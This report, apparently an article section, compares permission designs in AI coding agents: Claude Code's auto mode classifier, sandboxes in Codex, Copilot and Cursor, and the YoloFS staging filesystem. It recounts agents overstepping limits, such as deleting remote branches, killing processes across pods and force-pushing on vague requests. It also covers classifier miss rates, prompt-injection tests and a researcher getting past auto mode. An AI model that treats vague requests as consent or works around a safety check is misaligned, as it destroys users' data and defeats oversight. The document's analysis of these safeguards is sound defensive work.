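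Those samples differ in how much they rely on attention. A ban on reading secrets works without anyone reading a prompt, but requiring approval for shell programs could add many prompts to a developer's day. An administrator who mandates that approval may increase approval fatigue while appearing to tighten control. Administrators get the most from rules that apply without a prompt, such as a ban on bypass mode, and should save mandatory prompts for rare actions.

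A central ban can also block legitimate work, because its author doesn't know what each task requires. Developers who keep running into it may look for another tool, much as repeated sandbox failures led some users to turn the sandbox off. Maintaining good rules for many teams is also a lot of work. Anthropic, the vendor, reports that one customer, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-curated allowlists. The report includes no figures on losses before or after the change.

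Many of the people who lost data had no administrator. Shumer and Tassos were working on their own machines, and Grigorev ran his own platform. Claude Code lets users switch off bypass mode in their own settings, so that they have to edit a file before they can skip every prompt. Unlike an employee under a central policy, they can undo that restriction at any time.

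## How Anthropic changed permission prompts in Claude Code

Users can save rules to reduce repeated prompts, but only the vendor can change which actions the product is built to prompt for. Anthropic has done this twice in Claude Code, first with a sandbox and then with a second model that reviews actions in the user's place.

At launch, Claude Code let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, this was workable only because the average user was a developer, who could read shell commands and knew what `rm -rf` does. Approval fatigue still "showed up within weeks".

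| Date | Change | How a new interactive session started |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Prompts before writes, shell commands and network use | Manual mode |
| October 2025 | Optional sandbox for shell commands | Manual mode, sandbox off |
| 24 March 2026 | Auto mode, as a preview on the Team plan | Manual mode |
| 10 July 2026 | Auto mode for all users | Manual mode |
| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode as the default on Pro, Max and Team plans | Auto mode on those plans, Manual mode elsewhere |
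| By December 2026 | The same default on every plan and cloud provider | Auto mode |

The dates for March and July come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans.

The last row of the table has exceptions. According to Claude Code Docs, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode from version 2.1.283 onwards. As recently as September, the docs listed Manual mode as the default for Enterprise plans, API keys and cloud providers such as Amazon Bedrock, and users in those groups who haven't updated since then still start in Manual mode. Scripted runs, using `claude -p` or Anthropic's developer kit, also start in Manual mode, as do sessions with a model too old for auto mode or in an organisation whose administrator has turned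 it off.

### The sandbox

*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, October 2025) gives approval fatigue as one reason for adding a sandbox to Claude Code. The operating system stops the agent's shell commands, and any programs they start, from writing outside the working folder or contacting network addresses the user hasn't allowed. The harness can then let commands run without a prompt.

Anthropic reported that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. This figure does not measure lost files, and Anthropic's employees presumably find the sandbox easier to configure than most users do.

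Other users get this benefit only if they set it up. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is still off by default, and commands keep triggering prompts until the user both turns it on and selects an auto-allow setting. On Windows, the sandbox works only if Claude Code runs inside WSL2, the Linux system that Windows can host. The developer who lost 48,218 files through Windows junctions in September 2026 therefore couldn't have used it in an ordinary Windows installation.

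Like any sandbox, this one doesn't protect the project's own files, and by default a command can also read most of the machine, including files that hold passwords and keys. But the limit on writing is what matters for the home directory deletions described earlier. If the December 2025 command with the stray tilde had run in this sandbox, it would have deleted the three project folders but failed on its fourth target, the home directory.

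### "Clean up old branches"

Auto mode decides whether a command should run, but doesn't restrict what the command can reach. Anthropic illustrates this with an example adapted from its internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a Git repository. Local branches are on the user's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues may also use. The agent listed the remote branches and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

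In auto mode, that command goes through the following steps:

1. Claude Code checks it against the user's rules and a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search. Those tools run immediately. Narrow allow rules still apply, but Claude Code sets aside rules that would allow almost any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect them afterwards in version control. Deleting remote branches takes a shell command, so it goes on to the classifier.
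3. The classifier makes a fast check. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and outputs a single yes or no. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this point, but this one doesn't.
4. The classifier looks at the same input again, this time reasoning step by step. It compares the action with a list of things to block, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The deletion can't be undone, and the user may have meant only local branches, so the classifier blocks it.
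5. Claude Code returns the block to the agent as the result of its tool call, with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. The agent might delete only local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the run has no user present, it ends the process.

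If the classifier fails to return a verdict, for instance because the connection times out, Claude Code denies the action.

The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't bias the classifier toward approval, and removed the output because a file or web page can contain hostile instructions. The classifier therefore lacks any facts that appear only in that output. In Grigorev's case, it would not have had the contents of the state file that made `terraform destroy` so dangerous.

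The default rules block `terraform destroy` whatever the state file contains, along with production migrations and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. They also block a recursive delete that targets a shell variable whose value doesn't appear in the conversation. The agent can clear that block by writing out the real path, which is far easier to judge. Since the summer, the classifier has also received the repository's current status before a Git command that could discard uncommitted work.

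The user can still override a block, because the agent can report it and ask for permission. If the agent had told Grigorev that a safety check had stopped `terraform destroy`, he might have looked again at what the command would delete, or he might have told the agent to go ahead.

Other blocks are clearly valuable. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran. A user following such a long session could not be sure of catching them in time.

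### Error rates

Before the March launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The table shows the results for the fast check alone, then for the full process.

| Actions tested | Number | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
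| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

With the fast check alone, the classifier would stop about one in twelve ordinary actions, which few people would tolerate for long. The slower check clears nearly all of those false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the fast check correctly flagged.

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which a model may also be more likely to miss. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now normally runs on Sonnet 5.

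The 0.4% figure is much more precise, and it makes another of Anthropic's claims look weaker. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, a session with 26 such actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms could therefore account for almost all of Gusto's figure. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had seen made sense, which is some evidence against that, but nobody has published a count of how many were correct.

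### Mistaking a vague request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. The request is related to force-pushing but doesn't mention it. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one.

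"Clean up old branches" is just as vague. Anthropic presents it as a case that auto mode is meant to block, and its instructions to the classifier cover almost the same wording, but the classifier tends to fail on this kind of request.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It also tested a version that received only the tool calls, without the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's messages are the classifier's only evidence of consent, and users' instructions to agents are seldom precise.

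The user doesn't have this problem, because they know whether they meant the remote branches. But they may not know what the command will do, and a permission prompt requires them to judge that. A question such as "local branches only, or remote ones too?" is instead about something only the user can know.

However, Claude Code Docs say that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request explicitly depends on them. This suits a long job that runs overnight, but a vague request is then more likely to stay vague until the classifier has to interpret it.

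### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately from 0 to 10 for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

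Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. These figures usefully supplement the experiment with paid testers because they cover actual damage in real sessions, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

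Users had chosen their mode, since auto mode did not become the default until August, and some switch depending on the work. An engineer at Gusto, for example, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call himself when a session touches production infrastructure, which Anthropic encourages. If others do the same, the manual group contains more of the jobs in which a mistake can reach severity 7, so manual mode would look worse even if both modes protected people equally well. The comparison could also be biased the other way, because people use auto mode for long tasks, which give the agent more opportunities to cause harm.

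Counting only flagged sessions creates a separate problem. To find the risk of an ordinary session, the flagged share has to be included:

*flagged harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with harm*

Anthropic published only the second factor. If its monitoring flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4), flagged harm per session would be the same in both modes. Longer sessions could well attract more flags. If the monitoring flagged both kinds equally often, the published ratio would hold for all sessions, apart from any harm the monitoring missed. Anthropic also did not publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

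The grading model may share the classifier's main weakness, which is treating unauthorized actions as authorized. For example, the classifier might wrongly treat a request to tidy up a pull request as consent to a force-push. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the harm as something the user asked for, and the 2.4% will not include that session. This error can also affect manual sessions, but it would undercount harm more in auto mode, because the harmful actions that got past the classifier are disproportionately ones that a model had already mistaken for authorized.

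It is also unclear how much users reviewed in the manual sessions. Many of them had probably saved broad allow rules, which auto mode sets aside. Part of auto mode's advantage may come from setting those rules aside, rather than from the classifier having better judgment than a person who reads a prompt.

The result makes it less likely that auto mode does much worse than manual approval as people actually use it. It can't show that switching modes would cut a given user's risk by more than half. Anthropic could have tested that by randomly assigning the default when it introduced the change in August and comparing all sessions in the two groups, including the unflagged ones.

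### Outside tests

The least favourable results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation of auto mode, published eleven days after its launch. The researchers wrote 128 requests for work that keeps servers and software running. Each request made the user's goal clear but left the scope, the possible damage or the level of risk unstated. For each of 253 actions that changed something, they compared auto mode's decision with their own judgment of what the request had authorized.

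Auto mode let through most of the actions it should have stopped, a far higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. Some of those actions were of kinds that auto mode passes without review, but the classifier also missed most of the ones it examined. Yet it blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined, compared with 0.4% of all ordinary actions in Anthropic's test. The classifier was therefore poor at telling harmless actions from those it should have stopped when the request didn't settle what was allowed, not simply too lenient.

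Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to a different workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. That seems right, because they chose requests that leave consent unclear, which is where Anthropic had already found most of its classifier's errors. Their judgments about what a vague request authorizes are also open to dispute, since another careful reader might have allowed some of the actions they judged unauthorized. Anthropic also made changes in the months after the test. But for people who often give agents vague instructions, the miss rate is likely to be above 17%.

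Anthropic also paid for outside tests of deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the repository and its surroundings. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the attacks Anthropic hadn't received, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught.

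A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text in a web page or file to try to take control of the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This adds little to the case for the classifier, because the latest Claude models also resisted nearly all of these attacks in bypass mode, where the average success rate was 0.09%.

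Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher got past auto mode in a few trials in August and was told in reply that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access.

### The argument over the default

Critics of auto mode object to relying on a check that is known to fail. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* points out that a 17% miss rate lets through roughly one in six dangerous actions. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He would prefer to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm.

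Anthropic wrote in May that model-level protection will never be completely effective, "which is why it can't stand alone". Yet in a standard Claude Code installation, auto mode is on and the sandbox is off. At the March launch, Anthropic recommended using auto mode in isolated environments, but by September its documentation listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", with a sandbox or container as an extra layer of defence.

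Anthropic has a practical reason to leave the sandbox off. It calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and some work requires access to the network or the rest of the machine. But Codex and Cursor ship with their sandboxes on, so these difficulties can't be prohibitive for every product.

Anthropic's main reply to critics is that auto mode should be compared with what people were doing before. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in bypass mode, which misses all overreach, while auto mode misses 17%. Many other users were approving nearly every prompt, and in Anthropic's experiment the classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands while people stopped 13.6%.

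Agents in auto mode also do more work, which could offset some of this gain. Vorwerck writes that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, and Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests. But by the experiment's figures, auto mode would let through more dangerous commands than human review only if agents attempted nearly eight times as many, and the increase in output is far smaller than that. The larger concern is that people who aren't being interrupted may not be watching, and may discover a loss hours later.

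The comparison is different for users who read every prompt, as Anthropic conceded in March. It said then that auto mode was meant mainly for people who would otherwise skip prompts, but making it the default also moved people who read them. Users who had explicitly set another starting mode kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once about switching. Careful users who were happy with Manual mode had no reason to save that choice, because it was already the default, so Claude Code showed them a notice and started their new sessions in auto mode. They can switch back with a keystroke or change the setting permanently, if they understand from the notice what they have lost.

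Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Two companies that Anthropic chose as success stories also add their own limits rather than leave everything to auto mode's classifier. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. One of them also returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Garner Health's platform manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

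The advice to review high-stakes work by hand helps only if the user can recognise that work in advance. The engineer at Gusto can, because he knows when he is working on live systems. Lemkin's team did not know that its development database was also the live one, so it would have had no reason to leave auto mode before asking the agent to run a test.

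## How OpenAI, GitHub, Cursor and Google changed their permission settings

Claude Code now normally starts with model review on and its sandbox off. OpenAI's Codex starts with its sandbox on and model review optional. GitHub Copilot starts with neither and asks the user for approval.

In the table below, the entries for Codex and Copilot come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Microsoft owns GitHub and makes VS Code, the code editor where many people use Copilot. The entries for Cursor and for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, come mostly from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses. The entry for Antigravity comes from reports about the loss of the D: drive.

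| Product and date | Default | Bypass mode | Sandbox on by default | Change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | Works freely inside the project; asks before leaving it or using the network | Full Access, or `--yolo`: "not recommended" | Yes | Auto-review, April 2026 |
| Copilot, November 2026 | Manual permissions: runs common read-only commands, asks before risky ones | Allow all, with a warning at first use | No | Choice of permission levels, March 2026; model review by November |
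| Cursor, 2026 | Edits files without asking; runs shell commands in a sandbox | Auto-run with its protections off | Yes | From lists of forbidden commands toward allowlists and a sandbox |
| Gemini CLI, 2026 | Asks before editing project files; refuses edits elsewhere | YOLO mode | No | Launched June 2025 |
| Antigravity, November 2025 | Unclear | Turbo, for terminal commands | Unclear | Launched November 2025 |

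The Antigravity reports describe one user's settings, so they don't establish the default settings for new users. It is also unclear whether Google changed the product's permissions afterwards.

### Codex: a sandbox, then a reviewer

Early versions of Codex had one setting with three levels, called suggest, auto-edit and full-auto, according to *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model* (Vaughan, 2026). OpenAI later replaced it with the separate sandbox and approval settings described earlier. A user can now turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox. Codex then works within the sandbox, and commands that need more access fail.

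Two details of Codex's default would have helped in some of the losses described earlier. The sandbox makes the project's Git folder read-only, so a bad deletion can destroy the working files but not the history. The drawback is that an ordinary `git commit` presumably needs approval, because it writes to that folder. Codex also checks at launch whether the project is under version control and, if it isn't, recommends starting in read-only mode.

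Codex had no Windows sandbox when David Wiesen joined its team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or turn on Full Access, Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. InfoQ (2026) reported that OpenAI considered the disposable virtual machine that Microsoft supplies with Windows but rejected it because Codex needs direct access to the developer's own tools and files. By November 2026, when Bolin (2026) described the system in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, it covered macOS, Linux and Windows.

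The sandbox removes most prompts but leaves many. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

1. 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and ran without approval.
2. 720 needed to leave it. With manual approval, each of these would have stopped the user.
3. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and denied 7.
4. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user.

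At that rate, a turn with 300 tool calls would produce about 22 prompts under manual approval. In this example, auto-review cuts the number of stops by a factor of 240, close to OpenAI's claim of roughly 200. The ratios would differ for other kinds of work.

Under manual approval, the reviewer would have denied about 1 in 100 of the prompts shown to users. With Auto-review, every stop in the snapshot follows a denial, so users have much more reason to read the few requests that remain. This should make them less likely to miss rare targets, though OpenAI has not tested whether users read these requests more carefully.

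The user never sees the actions that the reviewer wrongly approves. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overreaching actions, missing about one in ten. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, but that figure covers only running hostile code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The figure falls to 90.2% when the other categories, including destructive deletion and data tampering, are added. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were judged not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. The lower figure is still more relevant to lost files. Neither figure is comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which came from real cases.

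Auto-review has access to more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer normally receives relevant command output and can run its own read-only checks. For a command like `terraform destroy`, it could in principle inspect the state file, although OpenAI says it rarely runs such checks. Command output can also expose the reviewer to hostile text, which is why Anthropic withholds it from Claude Code's classifier.

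Because Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, it adds no protection for the project files the agent is working on.

### Copilot: the user decides what the model won't approve

Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported that VS Code 1.111, released on 9 March 2026, added a menu with three levels of autonomy. Default Approvals kept the usual prompts, while Bypass Approvals and Autopilot removed them. The levels also applied to Copilot command-line sessions, according to GitHub (2026).

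Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* explained in May that in Bypass Approvals, the agent still stopped if it needed a decision from the user. Autopilot made such decisions itself. For a request such as "clean up old branches", that difference could matter more than the approval prompts.

By November, Microsoft had renamed the default level "Manual permissions" and the bypass level "Allow all", and turned Autopilot into a separate mode. It had also added "Assisted permissions", in which a language model evaluates each tool call. Approved calls run, and the rest go to the user.

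In Claude Code and Codex, a denial goes back to the agent first, and the user may never hear of it. Copilot asks the user instead, so it will interrupt people more often, and how well it works depends on how they respond to the prompts. In its documentation of the feature, Microsoft warns that the risk assessment "can make mistakes" but gives no error rates for the judge.

Copilot's sandbox is optional, and Microsoft still calls it a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows. It allows outbound network access by default, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, while Codex's sandbox blocks it. If a Copilot user turns on the sandbox but keeps that default, a test suite with production credentials could still wipe a remote database.

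Copilot's settings interact in two ways that could surprise a careful user. Manual permissions normally requires approval for deletion commands such as `rm` and `del`, and users can write rules that require a prompt for other commands. But Copilot can approve a sandboxed command before checking those rules, so turning on the sandbox may remove the usual prompt before a deletion in the project. Sessions that run in a separate worktree, a second working copy of the same repository, always use Allow all. The second copy protects the user's main copy from ordinary edits, but without a sandbox, a shell command can still reach the home directory.

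Some products always ask for approval before certain actions. Claude Code does this before deleting critical folders. Codex always requires approval for a call to a connected app or tool if the tool is labelled destructive, which works only if the tool's developer labelled it correctly. In VS Code, a user or an organization can exclude particular tools from automatic approval. Microsoft says these tools always need manual approval, but it also says the "Allow all" setting runs every tool call without confirmation, so it is unclear which takes precedence when both are set.

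### Cursor and Gemini CLI

Cursor has moved from a list of forbidden commands toward an allowlist. In the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, its filter for shell commands contained no built-in patterns, and users could add only patterns that allow a command. With an allowlist, users have to anticipate only the commands they need, rather than every command that could do damage. If they leave one out, the result is an unnecessary prompt, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden commands can result in a lost folder.

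Cursor pairs this with a sandbox for shell commands, but the sandbox doesn't cover its built-in tools for editing and deleting files. Cursor was the only one of the six products that let those tools change files outside the project by default. Unless the user had turned on Cursor's separate protection for outside files, the agent could mistakenly edit one without a prompt, and the sandbox wouldn't block it.

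Gemini CLI's defaults were nearly the reverse. Its built-in tools required approval before changing a project file and blocked changes outside the project. For shell commands, it relied on 75 patterns and a Docker-based sandbox that users had to turn on. A user who had approved a broad class of shell commands without turning on the sandbox therefore had little protection left.

### When a command fails in the sandbox

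Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports, 41 of which involved a sandbox that either blocked legitimate commands or left the project's own files open to deletion.

The resulting requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox can be hard to judge. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, the user asks Codex to replace a single word in a file just outside the project. Codex then asks permission to run a shell script that begins by checking whether the file exists. The user has to read the script to confirm that it only replaces the word.

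The products handle the problem differently:

- **Codex** sends the request to the user or, if the user has chosen it, to Auto-review. With prompts turned off, it sends no request, and the agent has to work within the sandbox.
- **Cursor** offers to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox.
- **Copilot** and **Gemini CLI** leave the sandbox off, so the problem arises only for people who turn it on. In Copilot, the sandbox continues to apply in Allow all, which lets a user avoid prompts without removing the boundary.

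Codex has the most options for reducing approval requests. A user can have it automatically reject some categories of request and keep asking about others. But OpenAI mainly advises users to adjust the boundary so that routine work fits inside it, by adding the specific folders the agent needs and narrow rules for build and test commands.

Users often choose broader rules instead. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. One person's configuration always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex in bypass mode. These users worked at the company that built the sandbox, so they probably knew what it was for.

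OpenAI makes a similar tradeoff on a smaller scale in its own published configuration, which adds the whole `~/development` folder to the sandbox. OpenAI writes that this lets Codex work there without asking. That should remove many prompts for someone who keeps several projects in the folder, but a deletion that starts one level too high could erase all of those projects.

Repeated requests can also come from an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. When Auto-review denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one denied action for a single retry, but Auto-review checks it again and may still refuse. Unlike "don't ask again", this override doesn't create a lasting rule, so a hasty approval can let through only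 one action.

### Which changes followed from fatigue or from an incident

OpenAI has linked its permission design to approval fatigue most explicitly. Its documentation says "the sandbox reduces approval fatigue" because the user no longer has to confirm every low-risk command. Trębacz and colleagues list three ways frequent prompts harm security: users switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules, or approve commands they don't fully understand because they lack expertise, are fatigued, or both. Wiesen says the new sandbox had to solve the problem of Windows users' poor choice of settings.

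Only one set of changes is clearly linked to particular losses. After GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux announced that OpenAI would revise the standing instructions it sends the model, add safeguards to the harness and guide "more users towards safer permission modes", as Slashdot quoted him. By August, Codex was checking deletion targets, which fits the promise to add safeguards.

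The third is harder to trace. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025) said only "Exercise caution before doing so" about Full Access. By June 2026, a month before the deletions, the documentation marked the equivalent command-line option as an elevated risk and "not recommended". The option's full name, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, includes a warning that its alias, `--yolo`, lacks.

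The ChatGPT desktop app, which can also run agents on the user's computer, has a stronger warning: Full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss, leaks, or unexpected behavior". As of September, users had to enable the mode in the app's settings before it appeared in the permissions menu, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions page. This arrangement could be part of the promised guidance, but it may predate the deletions, because TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* quoted the same warning from the settings in July. Users also had to enable Auto-review in the settings, so the safer alternative was no easier to turn on than the mode it was meant to replace.

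For the other vendors, timing alone is weak evidence that an incident prompted the change. VS Code's permission menu arrived eleven days after Grigorev lost his database, but he was using Claude Code, and such a menu takes time to build. Microsoft presents Assisted permissions as a way to reduce interruptions, which relates to fatigue but not to a specific loss. Cursor may have moved toward allowlists and a sandbox because of complaints about deleted files, but it may also have simply wanted its agent to stop less often.

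### The wider pattern

Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 production agent systems. As of April 2026, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, 15 asked for approval while the agent was running, and 14 let users write policies. None used a second model to check actions against the user's request, and they reported "zero production adoption" of screening adapted to an action's risk.

That statement is no longer true. In Copilot's Assisted permissions, a model approves the calls it considers safe and sends the others to the user, which closely fits the definition of risk-based screening. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review each examine only some of the agent's actions, but they compare those actions with what the user asked for, so the count of zero for that type is also out of date.

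The statement was already doubtful when the review appeared in May, because Anthropic had released auto mode as a preview in March, OpenAI had released Auto-review in April, and both companies' agents were among the 21 systems. Block's *Goose Permission Modes* had described a simpler form in August 2025, in which an open-source agent asked for approval only for tools it judged capable of changing something, such as file edits and deletion commands. Whether that counts depends on how much risk assessment the term requires, since sorting tools by whether they can change something ignores what a particular change would destroy.

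Wang and colleagues argued that the zeros showed companies had learned from experience that human participation was more reliable than any automated alternative. But within months, several of those companies had moved approvals from people to models, and Anthropic had made this the default, so the adoption figures were a poor guide to what vendors would trust.

Their other arguments don't depend on the counts. They point out that a request is often too vague for any model to work out what the user would allow, because only the user has the missing information. Anthropic's finding that most of its classifier's failures come from reading consent into vague requests supports this. They also recommend combining automatic filtering with human judgment where it matters most, and Copilot's Assisted permissions is an attempt to do that.

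### Turning off bypass mode across an organization

On 17 June 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting that stops Copilot from skipping permission prompts on the command line and in VS Code. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) says that Copilot fetches the setting automatically for everyone with a licence through the company's Business or Enterprise account. The change came three weeks before the GPT-5.6 deletions, so it can't have been a response to them.

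Codex administrators can block full access by leaving it out of the list of sandbox modes they permit. They can also restrict who reviews requests, for example by requiring a person or allowing Auto-review.

By November, Microsoft gave organizations more control. They could set the starting permission level, require the sandbox and block individual levels, which stayed visible in the menu but could not be selected. Setting only the starting level is a weak control because employees can still switch to any other level.

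When such settings apply, VS Code also disables the Claude and Codex agents it can normally run alongside Copilot. Without that rule, an employee blocked from using Allow all could open one of them in the same window and choose its bypass mode. The employee could presumably still start one in a separate terminal, so to enforce the ban, a company has to manage each product its developers use.

A ban on bypass mode also leaves standing rules in place unless the administrator deals with them too. A developer who can no longer choose Full Access or Allow all may instead allow every Python command, as some of OpenAI's staff did. A required sandbox is harder to get around this way, provided users can't write rules that let commands run outside it.

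## Designs that show effects and allow undoing

With prompts, allowlists and classifiers, the decision whether to run a command depends mostly on its text. This works poorly for commands such as `make test`, whose text doesn't show what they will change. Alternatively, the agent can work on a staged copy of the files, and the user can then see what changed and decide once, at the end, whether to keep the result.

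Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 incident reports, built a system of this kind called YoloFS. It is a filesystem (the layer of an operating system that stores and finds files) that sits between the agent and the user's real files. It runs on Linux and works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI.

### One build command in YoloFS

Suppose an agent runs `cargo build` to compile a Rust program, and one of the program's dependencies is malicious. During the build, the dependency deletes a source file and tries to read the user's private key. This scenario is based on one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, with an added hidden deletion like those in their tests.

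1. The build starts without a prompt, because YoloFS doesn't ask about commands.
2. The package deletes `src/utils.rs`. YoloFS marks the file as missing in the agent's view of the disk but leaves the real file alone. If the package had changed the file instead, YoloFS would have put the changes in a separate copy.
3. The package tries to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, a key for logging in to other computers. Staging can't help here, because nobody can undo the reading of a secret. YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user whether it may read that file. The user refuses, and can make the answer permanent. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access.
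4. When the build ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of effects: some new compiled files, a deleted source file and a blocked read.
5. The agent notices that a build shouldn't delete source code. It returns to the snapshot from before the command and tries a different package. YoloFS keeps the abandoned version in case going back was a mistake.
6. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes, then commits them to the real disk, discards them or leaves them staged. The agent can't commit changes or answer permission questions itself.

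The question in step 3 is much easier to answer than a prompt for `cargo build`, because a user can know that the build shouldn't read a private key without understanding the build. The answer also applies to the file no matter which command tries to read it, so it avoids the weakness of rules that match a command's text.

Existing undo features cover much less. Git tracks only selected files inside a project, and an agent can delete the folder that holds the history. Claude Code's `/rewind` command restores earlier versions of files, but according to Anthropic, it doesn't restore files changed by shell commands or most files edited by subagents. Shell commands caused most of the deletions described in earlier sections, so a feature like `/rewind` would not have restored those files.

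### Hidden damage and saved prompts

Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents notice hidden damage in 11 small projects. In each, they gave the agent an ordinary task, such as cleaning up build files, using a command that also did damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. When a code formatter deleted two documentation files, for example, Claude checked the changes, went back to the earlier snapshot and then read the script to find out why. The researchers had not told it to look for destructive changes.

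In the other three projects, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original, and Claude took this to be normal. These failures are worrying because the harmful commands in real incidents also often looked like part of the task. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but no people took part in the test.

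YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* counts all 11 cases as caught by YoloFS and gives Codex a score of zero, although Codex asked the user every time. The difference is partly justified because Codex's prompts showed only the command, while YoloFS's final review would list the deleted files. But preventing the damage still depends on the user saying no in all 11 of Codex's cases and in YoloFS's last three.

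A second test counted the prompts on 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. A program simulated the user and selected "don't ask again" whenever it could. The last column is calculated from the rounded averages.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Prompts YoloFS saved over 112 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | about 55 |
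| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | none |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | about 100 |
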